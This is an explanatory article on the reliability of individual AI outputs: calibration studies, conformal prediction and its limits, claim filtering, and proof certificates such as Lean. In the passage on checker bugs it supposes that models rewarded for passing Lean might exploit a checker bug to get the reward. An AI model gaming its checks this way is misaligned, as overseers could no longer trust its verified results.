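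Changing a question slightly can reveal more than repeating it. When Provatas and Georgakopoulos-Soares sent JEV each cybersecurity question four times, its answer changed on 9% of them, compared with 37% when they listed the options in four different orders. Averaging over the four orders raised accuracy by 3.8 percentage points, while averaging four identical calls made no clear difference. But a model that has learned a wrong fact will probably repeat it regardless of the order of the options.

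Asking a different company's model helps with errors that only one model makes. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) compared models from six companies and found that they tended to fail on the same questions. At least four of the six failed on 47% of the questions that at least one model got wrong. A provisional regrading cut that share to 14%, so the size of the overlap is unclear.

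### How good are the scores?

In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), researchers asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open mathematical conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave each a probability of success, then spent about three weeks trying to settle them. The researchers dropped 13, mostly because someone had already settled them or the statement was faulty. Of the other 87, the model settled nine, with proofs or counterexamples that the proof checker Lean verified.

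| Stated probability of success | Conjectures | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The average stated probability was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but there were only nine. The ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 that stating 50% every time would have given. But the AUROC was 0.714, and the 17 conjectures that the model rated at 75% or more were over three times as likely to be solved as the rest. A mathematician could use the stated probabilities to decide what to try first, but not to predict success. Even the ranking is uncertain, because with so few successes the true AUROC could be anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.9.

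The choice of problems probably made the model look worse. The list included only conjectures that the model rated at 50% or more. When a forecaster guesses too high on some problems and too low on others, a cutoff like this mostly keeps those where the guess was too high. The scores on the list would then be too high even if they were right on average over all problems. Anyone who asks a model many questions and acts only on the most confident answers runs the same risk.

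On ordinary questions, some models do much better. *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave 15 models 200 unpublished four-option questions three times each. Some required careful arithmetic or spatial reasoning, and others had answers that were almost impossible to know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the best (lowest) Brier scores, at 0.103. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence.

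The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so these results don't measure calibration alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 82.7% of the questions right, and would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. Its actual score shows that its confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question got only 70.5% right but scored 0.105, and would have scored 0.208 by stating 70.5% every time. By this comparison, the volunteer was much better than Gemini at knowing which answers to doubt. However, this was only one person, and both companies have released stronger models since.

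In Sánchez's audit, which is closer to office work, six models answered 41 questions three times each from a folder of invented financial documents. With only the relevant documents in the folder, GPT-5.6-sol gave all 123 of its answers at least 90% confidence. Its confidence averaged 98.5%, and 82.9% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave 97 answers at least 90% confidence, averaging 94.5%, and 94.8% of them were right. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents, Fable 5's accuracy on answers given at least 90% confidence fell to 88.9%, but its average confidence in such answers hardly changed. Across all six models, 72% of the wrong answers with a stated confidence had a confidence of 80% or more.

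GPT-5.6-sol's true gap between confidence and accuracy is probably smaller than it looks. Sánchez found that the automatic grader had rejected some right answers because a date or an amount was written differently in the answer key. Under the provisional regrading, the 72% fell to about 50%. Two of the 41 questions were also defective.

Agents that work through many steps give useful confidence scores only at the end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models do long research tasks and state their confidence at every step. Confidence at the last step predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any score based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60. Agents often switch lines of search, so an early score may apply to a line they later drop. One agent, looking for a headmaster who became an ambassador, lowered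 its stated confidence from 70% to 55% just before it found the right man, and finished at 95%. At the end of a task, stated confidence also usually predicted success better than agreement between eight complete runs, with about an eighth of the computation.

Results were much weaker in *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026), which used 347,496 answers from six fairly small open models. The researchers trained various programs to predict whether an answer was right, then tested them on new sets of medical, legal, financial, mathematical and general questions. The best AUROC was 0.672, from a program that read the model's whole written reasoning, which means it scored a wrong answer above a right one about a third of the time. The best ECE was 0.148. The models' stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.603 and an ECE of 0.279.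 On one set of medical questions, nearly all the methods gave scores with little relation to accuracy. The researchers didn't test repeated sampling because it would have taken too much computation.

The research agents may have had better scores than models answering from memory because they could check their answers against web pages. But the agents in the study also ran on larger models, so the comparison can't establish why their scores were better.

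### Training for calibration

Developers can reward a model for stating confidence that matches its accuracy. One method gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then subtracts the squared difference between that score and the stated confidence. A wrong answer loses 0.90 points if the model stated 95% confidence, but only 0.01 if it stated 10%.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that the three models they examined stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many answers were wrong. Because a model learns only from the confidence levels it tries, it rarely learns that low confidence can be rewarded. Their remedy, CalibSFT, first trains the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence levels. The original model answers each question 50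 times, and the target confidence for each answer is the average of the share of right answers and that answer's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If 30 of the 50 answers are right, the target is 80% for a right answer and 30% for a wrong one.

They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on mathematics only, and tested it on both mathematics and general questions.

| | ECE, mathematics | ECE, general | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, general |
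|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| With the confidence reward | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| With CalibSFT, then the reward | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.86 | 0.71 |

Training helps, and adding CalibSFT did not reduce accuracy. But on general questions the best version's confidence was still off by 18 percentage points on average, about twice as much as on mathematics. A developer who reports a trained model's calibration should therefore test it on subjects outside the training set.

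### What a score of 95% licenses

A doctor can reasonably treat a model's diagnosis with 95% stated confidence as about 95% likely to be right if a test of the same version of the model on similar patients found that about 95% of such diagnoses were right. The test must include enough of these diagnoses to estimate that share precisely. If 95 of 100 were right, the true share could be anywhere from 89% to 98%, so the error rate could be more than double the 5% the doctor expects. If 950 of 1,000 were right, the range narrows to between 93% and 96%.

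If the test found that a different share of answers at that confidence were right, the doctor should use that share instead of the model's number. On Sánchez's original grading, an answer from GPT-5.6-sol at 98% confidence was about 82% likely to be right, at least for questions like those in the audit. If nobody has tested the scores on similar cases, the doctor can't use the model's 95% as a probability. Scores that separate right answers from wrong ones well can still help a hospital decide which diagnoses a doctor should check first, or help set a conformal threshold.

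The 95% also applies only if the doctor knows nothing relevant beyond what went into the score. Suppose a new blood test gives a result that is one-fifth as likely if the diagnosis is right as if it is wrong. The odds that the diagnosis is right fall from 19:1 to 3.8:1, and the probability falls from 95% to 79%. If the model had already seen the blood test, the doctor should not make this adjustment, because the 95% may already reflect the result.

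## What does a conformal guarantee promise about one output?

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in a 2005 book, returns a list of possible answers instead of one answer with a confidence score. The list is long enough to include the right answer with a probability that the user chooses, such as 90%. The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is badly calibrated, although poor scores produce long lists. The 90% is an average over many cases, not the probability that this particular output is right.

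### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a hospital has a model that gives every possible disease a probability, and wants lists that miss the right diagnosis for at most 10% of patients. The standard version of the method, split conformal prediction, takes four steps:

1. Choose a score for how badly an answer fits the model's output. A simple one is 1 minus the probability the model gave that answer.
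2. Collect a calibration set of cases with known answers that played no part in training the model, here 99 patients. Compute the score of the right diagnosis for each.
3. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. The rank comes from (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90.
4. For a new patient, list every disease whose score is at or below the threshold. This list is the prediction set.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.93, the list contains every disease to which the model gives a probability of at least 7%. If the model gives a patient a 60% probability of pneumonia, 30% of heart failure and 10% of a blood clot in the lung, the list contains all three. If it gives another patient a 96% probability of pneumonia, the list contains only pneumonia.

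With n calibration cases and an error level α, the rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. If the rank is greater than n, the threshold is infinite and the list contains every disease. A finite threshold therefore requires at least 9 calibration cases for an error level of 10%, and at least 9,999 for an error level of 1 in 10,000.

The proof needs one assumption, that the 99 calibration patients and the new patient are exchangeable, so that every ordering of the 100 is equally likely. Random draws from one population meet this condition. Ignoring ties, the argument is short:

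- The score of the new patient's right diagnosis is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores.
- The list contains the right diagnosis exactly when that rank is 90 or lower.
- The probability of this is 90/100, or 90%.

For other values of n and α, the same argument gives a probability of at least 1 − α and less than 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). The argument doesn't require the model to be accurate. A model that assigned probabilities at random would also achieve 90%, but its lists would contain about 90% of all diseases.

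### What the 90% is a probability of

The 90% is the probability that the list will contain the new patient's correct diagnosis, calculated before anyone draws the 99 calibration patients or the new patient. It is an average over both draws.

The 90% guarantee applies to the procedure that produces the lists and is not the probability that a particular list contains the right diagnosis. If the model spreads its probability so thinly that no disease reaches 7%, the procedure returns an empty list, which is certain to miss the diagnosis. The same procedure can also return a list of every disease, and that list must contain the right one.

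In practice, a hospital collects one calibration set and keeps using the threshold it gives. The coverage, meaning the share of future lists that contain the right answer, depends on which 99 patients are in that set. If the patients are independent random draws, the coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, which has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give a coverage between 83% and 95%, and 46% of all sets give less than 90%. With 999 calibration patients, the 95% range narrows to between 88% and 92%.

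A hospital can also guard against an unlucky calibration set by using the 95th smallest of the 99 scores as the threshold. It can then be more than 95% sure of covering at least 90% of future patients, but its lists will be longer.

### How 90% overall can hide failure

Split conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, which is coverage on average over all cases. It does not guarantee conditional coverage, which is coverage among cases with given features, such as women over 80 with a pacemaker.

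Suppose nine-tenths of the prompts a model receives are easy and one-tenth are hard. On hard prompts the model tends to give the right answer a low probability, so that answer often misses the threshold. If the lists cover 98% of the easy prompts and 18% of the hard ones, overall coverage is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 18% = 90%, as promised. But someone with a hard prompt gets a list without the right answer 82% of the time.

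*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall and still wrong for every patient under 25.

### Why nobody can guarantee coverage for every case

Vovk in 2012, and Jing Lei and Larry Wasserman in 2014, proved that no method can usefully guarantee 90% coverage for every possible combination of features without further assumptions about the data. If a method that predicts a number by giving an interval guarantees this conditional coverage for every distribution the data could have, its intervals must have infinite expected length at almost every combination of features, except those with a positive probability of recurring exactly.

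Lee and Ren (2025) explain the intuition in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*. If the features include continuous measurements such as weight or blood sugar, no earlier patient matches the new one exactly. Earlier patients are then informative only if similar patients tend to have similar outcomes, and a guarantee that holds for every distribution can't assume that. Outcomes might change abruptly at this patient's exact combination of features without the calibration data showing it, so only an interval that includes every possible outcome is safe.

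A weaker guarantee would be 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude way to get this is to demand 99.5% coverage overall. The intervals then miss at most 0.5% of patients, so even if all the misses fell in one group with a tenth of the patients, they would make up only 5% of that group. Intervals with 99.5% coverage are usually very wide, but Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better. This is because the guarantee has to hold for every group of that size. With enough features, some odd combination of them could pick out a tenth of patients that includes nearly all the misses, and the data can't rule this out.

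The theorem leaves a hospital two options. It can assume that similar patients have similar outcomes, which is often reasonable, but then the guarantee no longer holds for all data. Or it can specify in advance the groups for which it wants a guarantee.

### Guarantees for chosen groups and features

If the groups don't overlap, the hospital can calibrate each one separately. Vovk and colleagues called this Mondrian conformal prediction. A separate threshold for hard prompts would raise coverage on them from 18% to at least 90%, provided someone can recognise a hard prompt before seeing the answer. But a calibration set of 99 prompts has only about ten hard ones, and with ten cases the threshold is the highest of their scores.

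Groups such as "over 80" and "has a pacemaker" overlap, and *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2023) presents a method that can handle such overlap. It starts from the fact that full conditional coverage is the same as correct average coverage under every possible weighting of cases by their features. Giving every case equal weight yields marginal coverage. Giving weight only to patients over 80 yields coverage for that group, and weights that rise smoothly with age yield a guarantee for populations that lean towards older patients. Covering every possible weighting is impossible, so the method covers only those built from a fixed list of features.

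Their threshold varies with the features. It might be a base value, plus one amount for patients over 80 and another for patients with a pacemaker. They fit these amounts by quantile regression, which estimates a percentile of the scores, such as the 90th, instead of their average. The fit includes the new case with a trial score, so that it treats the new case exactly like the calibration cases, and a version of the exchangeability argument still works. For a group G:

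1 − α ≤ coverage in G ≤ 1 − α + (number of groups) / ((n + 1) × G's share of cases)

The lower bound is the guarantee, and the upper bound limits how much longer than necessary the lists can get. With 20 groups, 999 calibration cases and a group that makes up 10% of those cases, the last term is 20/(1,000 × 0.1), or 20 percentage points, so coverage could be anywhere from 90% to 100%. With 9,999 cases, the term is 2 points. A randomised version of the method achieves exactly 90% coverage in each group.

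Someone still has to choose the groups, which is the reference class problem again, and coverage within a group is still an average. Lee and Ren propose limiting, roughly, the root mean square of the miss rate across neighbourhoods of similar cases instead of its plain average. This makes it harder for good coverage in one place to offset bad coverage in another. In the earlier example, the miss rate is 2% on easy prompts and 82% on hard ones. Its average over all prompts is 10%, but its root mean square is 26%, so those lists would fail a 10% limit.

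### Filtering a language model's claims

A list of possible answers suits a multiple-choice question, but not a request for a biography, which has too many acceptable answers to list. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, instead break the model's answer into separate claims and delete the least certain ones until everything left is true with a chosen probability.

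Suppose an answer makes four claims, with confidence scores of 95%, 80%, 60% and 40%, and only the claim at 60% is false. The filter deletes every claim scored at or below a cut-off, so removing the false claim requires a cut-off of at least 60%, which also deletes the true claim at 40%. For each of 99 calibration answers, the developer finds the lowest cut-off that removes every false claim, then uses the 90th smallest of these cut-offs for all new answers. By the same argument about ranks, there is at least a 90% chance that this cut-off removes every false claim from a new answer.

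Mohri and Hashimoto tested this filtering on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three data sets, and checked the claims by hand. Fewer than a third of the original biographies had no false claims. Filtering raised that share to about 80% and kept about half of the claims. For answers to questions people had typed into Google, filtering raised the share from 78% to 93% and removed about a quarter of the claims. The best practical way to score a claim was to count how often it reappeared when GPT-4 answered the same prompt five more times.

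The results also depended on the calibration set. When the researchers repeatedly split the 50 prompts into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of fully true answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across splits. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 answers.

Filtering can remove errors from an answer, but it can't correct them. In one algebra problem, GPT-4 got one of three terms wrong and so reached the wrong total. The filter removed the false statements, leaving two correct steps but no solution.

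An answer with no claims left also counts as true. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, found that filtering leaves many answers empty or uninformative when the target is high. Empty answers also weaken the guarantee for anyone who reads only the non-empty ones. If 40 of 100 filtered answers are empty and 10 contain a false claim, the filter has met its 90% target, but 10 of the 60 non-empty answers (17%) contain a false claim.

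### Cut-offs that depend on the prompt

Filtering with a single cut-off has the same weakness as other marginal guarantees. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) was an early response to this weakness and presents two methods. One learns a claim score that lets more claims survive. The other lets the guarantee itself vary, so a difficult prompt might get an answer that keeps most of its claims, with a stated probability as low as 50% that they are all true. This is more honest than deleting nearly every claim to reach 90%, and it makes the guarantee resemble a calibrated confidence score.

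In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) keep the target fixed and adapt the cut-off to each prompt. They train a small neural network to estimate from the prompt where the cut-off should lie, divide the claims' scores by that estimate, and calibrate one cut-off for the rescaled scores. They tested this on eight kinds of prompt with a target of 80%. For four of the eight, the table shows the share of answers from Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, in which every remaining claim was true.

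| Subject | One cut-off | Adaptive cut-off | Separate cut-off for each subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65% | 81% | 80% |
| Events | 74% | 78% | 79% |
| Biographies | 75% | 80% | 80% |
| Movies | 88% | 80% | 80% |

The adaptive method did nearly as well as separate calibration without being given the subject. But only its marginal coverage is proven, and the even results across subjects are an experimental finding that may not carry over to other prompts. Results for a single subject also varied by about 6 percentage points between random splits of the data. Because the claim scores separated true claims from false ones poorly, the single cut-off and the adaptive one each deleted about 81% of the correct claims, leaving fewer than five claims per answer on average.

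*Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) applies the method of Gibbs and colleagues to whole answers. A model answers the same question several times, a second model scores the answers, and the user receives those that pass a threshold adapted to the question's difficulty. The guarantee is that at least one of them is right with a target probability. With a 90% target on artificial data, coverage in the worst of ten difficulty groups rose from 57% with a single threshold to 89% with the adapted one. With a 95% target on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it rose from 80% to 88%, and the average number of answers returned fell from 4.7 out of 5 to 2.4.

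On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, the same method reached 76% overall coverage against a target of 80%. In these tests Ye and colleagues had also dropped every answer that came after the best-scoring one, a shortcut that their proof doesn't cover. A more cautious version without the shortcut reached 80%. It aims slightly above the user's target, so that coverage is very likely to meet that target with the particular calibration set in hand. This stronger guarantee needs the further assumption that the scores have a smooth distribution.

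A user who receives several answers still has to decide which one to believe. The guarantee doesn't help with that.

### When the case differs from the calibration data

All these guarantees assume that the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases. A small change can break this assumption. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and questions the same and changed only the numerical precision of the models' weights, which companies reduce to save memory, and the temperature, which controls how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible answers.

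Halving the temperature squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%. For the patient whose probabilities were 60% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure and 10% for a blood clot, the new figures are 78%, 20% and 2%. The blood clot is now below the 7% threshold, so it drops off the list, although the model has received no new information about the patient.

Doula and Mühlhäuser ran eight small models on a hard multiple-choice test at low precision and low temperature. When they calibrated with the same settings, coverage was the intended 90%. When they calibrated with the 11 other combinations of settings, coverage averaged 64% and fell as low as 51%. The effect differed between models and tests, and some mismatches raised coverage instead.

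The best fix is to recalibrate with the settings in use. If nobody knows which settings those will be, the hospital can calibrate under each combination and use the highest threshold, which guarantees coverage under all of them but lengthens the lists. This works only if the actual settings are among those it tried. A hospital that uses a model over the internet may never learn that the provider has changed a setting.

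The cases themselves can change too. Suppose 10% of the calibration patients were over 80, but 40% of the patients on a new ward are. The hospital can count each calibration patient over 80 four times and each of the others two-thirds of a time, to match the ward's mix of ages. Tibshirani and colleagues proved a coverage guarantee for this kind of weighting in 2019. The guarantee assumes that the hospital knows how the mix has changed, and that the ward's patients are otherwise like calibration patients of the same age. The method of Gibbs and colleagues covers many such changes at once, as long as they can be built from the chosen features. Neither method helps if a new virus changes which diseases cause the same symptoms.

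Chen and colleagues tested filtering under such changes. When they calibrated the filter on claims written by GPT-4 and used it on claims from a smaller model, the share of fully true answers fell below the target, especially in mathematics. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible falsehoods. Adding falsehoods to the calibration data restored the target only when they added at least as many as the test data contained, and the filter then left many more answers empty. To use this fix, a developer would have to know in advance how often the model will be misled.

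### When someone picks the case because it looks important

The guarantee may fail for the cases people act on, even if all the cases come from the same population. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes this as a problem of selective inference, in which a guarantee that holds on average may not hold for cases chosen by looking at the data.

A conformal guarantee limits the overall error rate, but the errors can be concentrated in the few cases that someone acts on. Suppose a company screens 10,000 chemical compounds at an error level of 1%, and the prediction set for each can contain "active", "inactive" or both. If the only wrong sets are 30 of the 100 that contain "active" alone, the overall error rate is 0.3%, well within the limit. But the company will spend its money on those 100 compounds, and 30 of them are inactive.

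Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite an analysis of a real drug discovery data set in which more than 30% of the promising predictions were wrong at a nominal error level of 1%. They see the same danger in a proposal to have doctors review a diagnosis only when the prediction set is large, because the small sets that skip review may miss the true diagnosis more often than the stated error level.

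The repair is to calibrate only on cases that would also have been selected. Each calibration case is swapped with the new case, and the selection rule is run again. If the rule selects the calibration case in the new case's place, that case joins a reference set, and the threshold comes from this set alone. Given that the rule selected the new case, the new case is exchangeable with the cases in the reference set, so the proof works again.

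For some rules the reference set is easy to find. Suppose a model rates 1,000 patients for risk and doctors see the 50 with the highest ratings. The reference set is the calibration patients rated higher than the 51st-ranked patient. If there are 49 of them, the threshold for a 10% error level is the 45th smallest of their scores. If there are only eight, the list has to include every possible outcome.

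The repair assumes that the patients were exchangeable before the selection, and that the order of the calibration cases does not affect which patients the rule picks. The hospital must also be able to rerun the rule, which it can do with a ranking by risk but not with a doctor's hunch that a patient needs attention. It could approximate a hunch by asking its doctors to read the calibration patients' records without seeing the diagnoses, mark the patients they would have singled out, and calibrate on those patients alone. That would work only if doctors judge old records the same way they judge a patient in front of them.

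## When can the output itself be checked?

Suppose someone asks a model for the largest whole number that divides both 1,071 and 462. The model answers 21 and adds that 21 = 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071. A reader can confirm with a calculator that 21 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. The equation rules out anything larger, because any number that divides both 462 and 1,071 must also divide 7 × 462 − 3 × 1,071, which is 21. So the answer is right, even if the model gets most such questions wrong.

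The equation is a certificate, something supplied with an output that lets a simple, trusted checker confirm that the output is correct. Error rates, confidence scores and conformal guarantees all use past cases to assess a new one, so they depend on how similar the cases are. A certificate concerns only the new case, so nobody has to choose a reference class.

A check is sound if it never passes a wrong output. An output that passes a sound check is therefore certain to be right, however unlikely that seemed beforehand. Even if the check is only nearly sound, the model's past accuracy hardly matters. Suppose a model is right 1% of the time, and a checker passes 95% of right outputs and one in a million wrong ones. By Bayes' theorem, an output that passes is 99.99% likely to be right. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was far too confident about open conjectures, but a mathematician can rely on the nine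 results that Lean verified.

### Certifying algorithms and compilers

A certifying algorithm returns a certificate with every answer. SAT solvers, for example, which engineers use to look for faults in chip designs, decide whether any setting of a list of yes-or-no variables satisfies a set of conditions. A setting that works certifies a "yes", since anyone can plug it in and check. A "no" is harder to certify, because 100 variables have about 10³⁰ settings. According to *Verified Substitution Redundancy Checking* (2024), modern solvers write out a formal proof that no setting works, and separate software, itself verified, checks the proof. The solver can then be a large program full of risky shortcuts, because if a bug leads it to a wrong "no", its proof will fail the check.

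Compilers, which translate programs into machine instructions, pose a similar problem. Proving that a compiler translates every program correctly takes enormous effort. In 1998 Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed translation validation, in which a separate program tries to prove after each run that the translated program behaves like the original.

For example, a compiler may replace division by 2 with a faster instruction that shifts a number's binary digits one place to the right. Both operations turn 7 into 3, dropping the remainder. But in the programming language C, −7 divided by 2 is −3, while the shift gives −4. Tests that used only positive numbers would miss the difference. A sound validator rejects the shift unless it can prove that the number will never be both negative and odd. It will also reject some correct translations because it can't find a proof, and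 the compiler then has to use the slower instruction. This form of abstention makes the program slower but not incorrect.

### A refutation with a proof attached

On October 26, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about 3-SAT, the version of the SAT problem in which each condition involves three variables. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, explains the result. The hypothesis was that, for some fixed c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time 2^(cn), where n is the number of variables. The model found an algorithm whose exponent grows more slowly than n, in proportion to n × log log n / √(log n).

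OpenAI released the result with a proof in Lean. People or models write a statement and its proof in Lean's formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the definitions, axioms and earlier steps. A reader who trusts the kernel doesn't need to follow the argument or know how often OpenAI's model makes mistakes.

It also doesn't matter who wrote the formal proof, because the kernel applies the same rules to every proof. For an earlier set of results, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model that found the arguments also turned each one into a Lean certificate. Those formal proofs are worth as much as anyone else's, even though a second opinion from the same model would be worth little.

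The certificate covers only the formal statement. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the Lean proof has (log log n)² in the exponent where the paper has log log n. Either version refutes the hypothesis, but the paper's sharper bound has no certificate. Readers relying on that bound have to check the paper's argument themselves or trust someone who has.

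### Does the formal statement say what people meant?

Suppose a programmer asks for a sorting program with a proof that its output is always in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept the proof. The programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input.

Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) considers a mismatch between a Lean formalization and the ordinary-language proof a bigger concern than bugs in Lean. It cites Alexander Bastounis and two colleagues, who argue that one formalization had this problem. If a model writes both the proof and the formal statement, it can carry a misunderstanding of the question into the statement. Lean's kernel won't catch that, so someone else should read the statement.

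Checking the formal statement is usually far less work than reading the proof. Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 13 million lines, while the theorem's statement fits on one. The statement about 3-SAT takes more care to check because it also has to define a formula, a computing machine and the machine's running time. The computer scientist Stefan Szeider checked it within a day and concluded, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, that the Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with the weaker bound.

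Szeider also calculated that the algorithm in the paper tries every setting of the variables on any input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a larger input. The theorem is correct, but a factory manager would be wrong to conclude from it that computers can now solve hard scheduling problems faster.

### Is the checker correct?

In September 2026 a security company produced a short "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that Lean accepted. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains the trick. One of Lean's functions returns a piece of a text string. If the requested piece starts extremely far beyond the end of the string, the function's definition gives an empty string, but the compiled code returned the whole string. The researchers proved both results, and therefore that an empty string equals a non-empty one. Any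 statement follows from a contradiction, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

The proof used an optional feature that relies on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel, and the kernel was not at fault. Lean lists this extra assumption when a user checks what a proof depends on. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Trail of Bits recommends following Lean's guidance on validating outside proofs and calls for more work on independent checkers, which would be unlikely to share the bug.

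How much such bugs matter depends on who writes the proofs. A commenter on Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) had heard that bugs in Lean's compiler seem to show up only in adversarial examples. Another replied that a swarm of AI agents might well exploit one. Developers train models to pass checks, and if a model is rewarded whenever Lean accepts its proof, exploiting a bug may be the easiest way to get that reward, even if an honest mathematician would be very unlikely to run into the bug.

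### Models that prove their own answers

Certificates can be hard to produce, even in mathematics. Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) discusses a theorem whose proof comes down to a single formula. One step is to show that a computer can evaluate the formula quickly. This is so obvious that Fortnow didn't mention it when he wrote out the proof in 2025, but it is very complicated to formalize. Formalization is getting easier, though. Before the post appeared, OpenAI had released a Lean proof of a result that Fortnow had used as an example of the difficulty.

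In an interactive proof, a powerful but untrusted prover answers questions from a weaker, trusted verifier. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) give the two standard requirements in *Neural Interactive Proofs*. Completeness means the verifier accepts a true claim with high probability when the prover is honest. Soundness means the verifier rejects a false claim with high probability, whatever the prover does.

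Rusins Freivalds' check of matrix multiplication uses random choices to catch errors reliably. Suppose a model multiplies two tables of numbers, A and B, each with 1,000 rows and columns, and reports the product C. Recomputing C by the usual method takes a billion multiplications. The verifier instead picks a random list r of 1,000 zeros and ones and compares A × (B × r) with C × r, which takes about three million. If C is wrong anywhere, the two results differ at least half the time, so a wrong C has less than one chance in a million of passing 20 checks with fresh lists. This probability comes from the verifier's random choices, so it applies to this one product, whichever model produced it, provided the model can't predict the lists.

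Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues use this idea in self-proving models, which they train to convince a fixed verifier that each answer is right. They demonstrated this with a small language model that finds greatest common divisors and supplies equations like the one for 21. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, point out that soundness holds against every prover, and so for any answer from any model, while the rate at which the model convinces the verifier is an average over a distribution of questions.

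If a self-proving model succeeds on 90% of questions, that figure has all the weaknesses of a benchmark score. But when the model fails, the user knows that it gave no valid proof and can look for the answer elsewhere. An average is much less dangerous when it measures how often users get a certified answer than when it measures how often answers are right.

A sound proof can also certify the average. Couteau, Melissaris and Paris (2026), in *Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation*, show how a model's owner can prove claims about its accuracy or calibration to an auditor. To detect a claim that is off by g, the auditor evaluates a number of outputs proportional to 1/g instead of 1/g². If g is one percentage point, that is on the order of 100 outputs instead of 10,000. This would help a hospital that doubts a vendor's benchmark score, but a doctor relying on a single output would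 still have only an average.

### When a person does the checking

Zhang and colleagues extend interactive proofs to cases where a fallible person questions a language model. The person accepts a claim only after it has passed a set number of checks. Suppose each check, done properly, exposes a false claim at least half the time, and the person makes a mistake in 2% of checks. A false claim then passes each check at most 52% of the time. A true claim passes each check at least 98% of the time if the model answers every question adequately. After five checks, at most 3.8% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones are accepted. Ten checks reduce the maximum for false claims to 0.15%, but they also lower the minimum for true claims to 82%.

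These bounds require checks with a known chance of exposing an error, and Zhang and colleagues leave each application to supply them. In one of their examples, a conference organizer checks a schedule by picking requirements at random. If there are 200 requirements and the schedule breaks only one, the organizer must check 190 different ones for a 95% chance of finding the broken one. Freivalds' check is much more likely to expose an error because a single wrong number in C affects the comparison for half of all possible lists. Questioning a model about a few steps of an argument is usually more like checking the schedule.

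### The arithmetic of fallible checks

Most checkers are colleagues, supervisors or other models, which are neither sound nor random in a controlled way. How much they help depends mainly on how often they pass a wrong output. Suppose an output is 90% likely to be right, and the checker passes 95% of right outputs.

| Share of wrong outputs the checker passes | Probability that a passed output is right | Probability that a rejected output is right |
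|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 31% |
| 10% | 98.8% | 33% |
| 50% | 94.5% | 47% |
| 95% | 90% | 90% |

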